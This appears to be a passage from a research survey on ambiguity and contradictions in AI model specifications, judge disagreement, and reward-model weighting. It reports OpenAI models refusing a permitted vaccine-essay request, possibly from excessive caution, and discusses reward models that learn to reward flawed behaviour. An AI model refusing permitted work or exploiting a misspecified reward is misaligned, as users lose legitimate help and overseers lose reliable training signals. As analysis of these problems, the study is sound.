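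The failure rates depend heavily on the judges. Among the requests with the most disagreement, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% if an objection from any one judge counted. The judges' agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One request was for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted an answer that left out both topics, because nothing in it was false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because the omissions made the course inaccurate.

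Checking for disagreement between models also misses departures from the specification that the models share. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, even though under the Model Spec they should present views from across the spectrum of opinion. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a tension in the document between accuracy and openness. The models could also have learned excessive caution in training. The refusals are a persistent departure in one direction, but neither they nor the models' agreement shows which explanation is right.

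In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked five models whether the answers in 1,000 real conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Claude's constitution, testing each rule separately. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about showing "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of them. On the five most disputed rules, telling all the models to use the same method of interpretation, such as reading a rule narrowly, usually reduced disagreement. The best method varied from rule to rule.

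*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to separate disagreement between readers of a rule from each reader's own uncertainty. The paper tests its measure on policies for people, not on AI specifications. Each reader gives a number x between 0 and 1 for how far a rule permits a particular case. The rule's ambiguity for that case is 4x̄(1 − x̄), where x̄ is the average. This equals the average of the readers' own uncertainty, 4x(1 − x), plus four times the variance between readers. The score is 1 both when ten readers all answer 0.5 and when five answer 0 and five answer 1, but it comes entirely from the readers' own uncertainty in the first case and entirely from disagreement in the second. In the second case, fitting a reward model to the pooled judgements would create the same hidden context as mixing beginners with specialists.

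Principles inferred from the judgements themselves are no clearer, and leave much of the decision to whoever applies them. Clifford and colleagues used language models to summarise preference data as short lists of principles. They then applied each list both by asking a model for a verdict based on the whole list and by taking a majority vote over the individual principles. The two methods agreed on only 73% of comparisons, or 78% after the researchers refined the principles.

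Some developers of rules for labelling conversations use disagreements over labels to correct the rules. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a process that traces each disagreement to a section of the rules and drafts a correction for a person to review. The process uses models from different companies because related models share biases and may agree on a reading that the rules don't support.

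### Contradictions in the specification

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* that models' behaviour is indirect evidence of faults in a specification. Models may behave differently because of their training or abilities, and outsiders do not know which version of a specification developers used to train a given model. If all the models resolve a contradiction the same way, their behaviour does not reveal it. The researchers therefore examined the text itself.

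They split the August 2026 version of the Model Spec into 405 rules, grouped related ones, and had Claude Opus 5 look for contradictions. Two rules counted as contradictory only if they had equal authority, they applied to the same realistic situation, and no response could satisfy both. The model also had to show that exceptions and examples elsewhere in the document did not resolve the conflict. It reported 13 candidates, and two human reviewers confirmed five. Four are in the table.

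| Situation | One rule | Another rule |
|---|---|---|
| A developer wants only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" for a program to read | Translate without comment | Point out false premises |
| A user wants comments added to broken code and only code in reply | Leave the rest unchanged | Return code that runs |
| A user asks for a fictional speech in favour of legal slavery | Do not impose a view on creative work | State that violations of human rights are wrong |
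| A local law requires an omission and forbids mentioning it | Obey the law | Tell the user about the omission |

The fifth case is weaker because it is not a contradiction by the paper's own definition. A parent who has described putting a child at risk asks for reassurance that she is not a bad mother. One rule permits the assistant to be polite to avoid worsening certain worries, and another forbids flattery. An assistant that declines to reassure her breaks neither rule, since the first permits politeness but does not require it.

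OpenAI's developers responded positively to the report and began internal discussions. The method found five cases among 405 rules, but nobody knows how many it missed. A simpler approach, which gave the model the whole document in one prompt, produced 16 reports, all of them wrong.

These contradictions matter for reward learning because they have to be resolved before training can continue. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that this is left to annotators and training algorithms, which gives them a lot of discretion. If most annotators prefer translations that point out the error about Canberra, a reward model fitted to their choices will systematically depart from the rule against comments. Its prior, human model and hypothesis space may all be sound, but an auditor who checked it only against that rule would blame the learner for a fault in the document.

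### Outside audits and self-checks

The studies of language models described so far are all external checks, in which researchers choose the test and decide what counts as a failure. *SpecEval* (2025), another external check, tests models against their own providers' published rules, and even the best-scoring models did not fully comply. OpenAI also publishes test prompts for measuring compliance with the Model Spec, but this is a check by the developer, and the model still has no part in deciding whether its objective is wrong.

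Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, give a research example of a reward model that assesses its own parts. It scores each step of a solution to a reasoning problem by the probability that the step leads to a correct answer. Instead of one scorer, it uses several, and a small network learns from separate data how far to trust each of them on a given step:

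weight ∝ prior weight × likelihood^(1/t) × exp(−score/c)

The likelihood measures how well a scorer predicted the share of attempts that succeeded from that step, and t controls how strongly this evidence counts. The last factor shifts weight towards scorers that give lower scores, more strongly when c is small. Qiao and colleagues added it because the training data often come from a stronger model than the one that later uses the scores, so the scores tend to be too high. They report more accurate scores and better results on reasoning problems that combine text and images.

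The check compares scorers only with each other, and the weights always add up to one. The weighting therefore cannot detect a mistake that every scorer makes, much as Bayes' rule does not detect when every hypothesis fits badly. The pessimistic factor helps only if the scores are too high.

The method also needs problems whose answers a program can check, so that the evidence about success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A reward model trained on human approval would have to use more human approval as its separate data. Dragan's diner would approve of the stolen reservation in the separate data too, so the scorers that had learned to reward it would receive the most weight.
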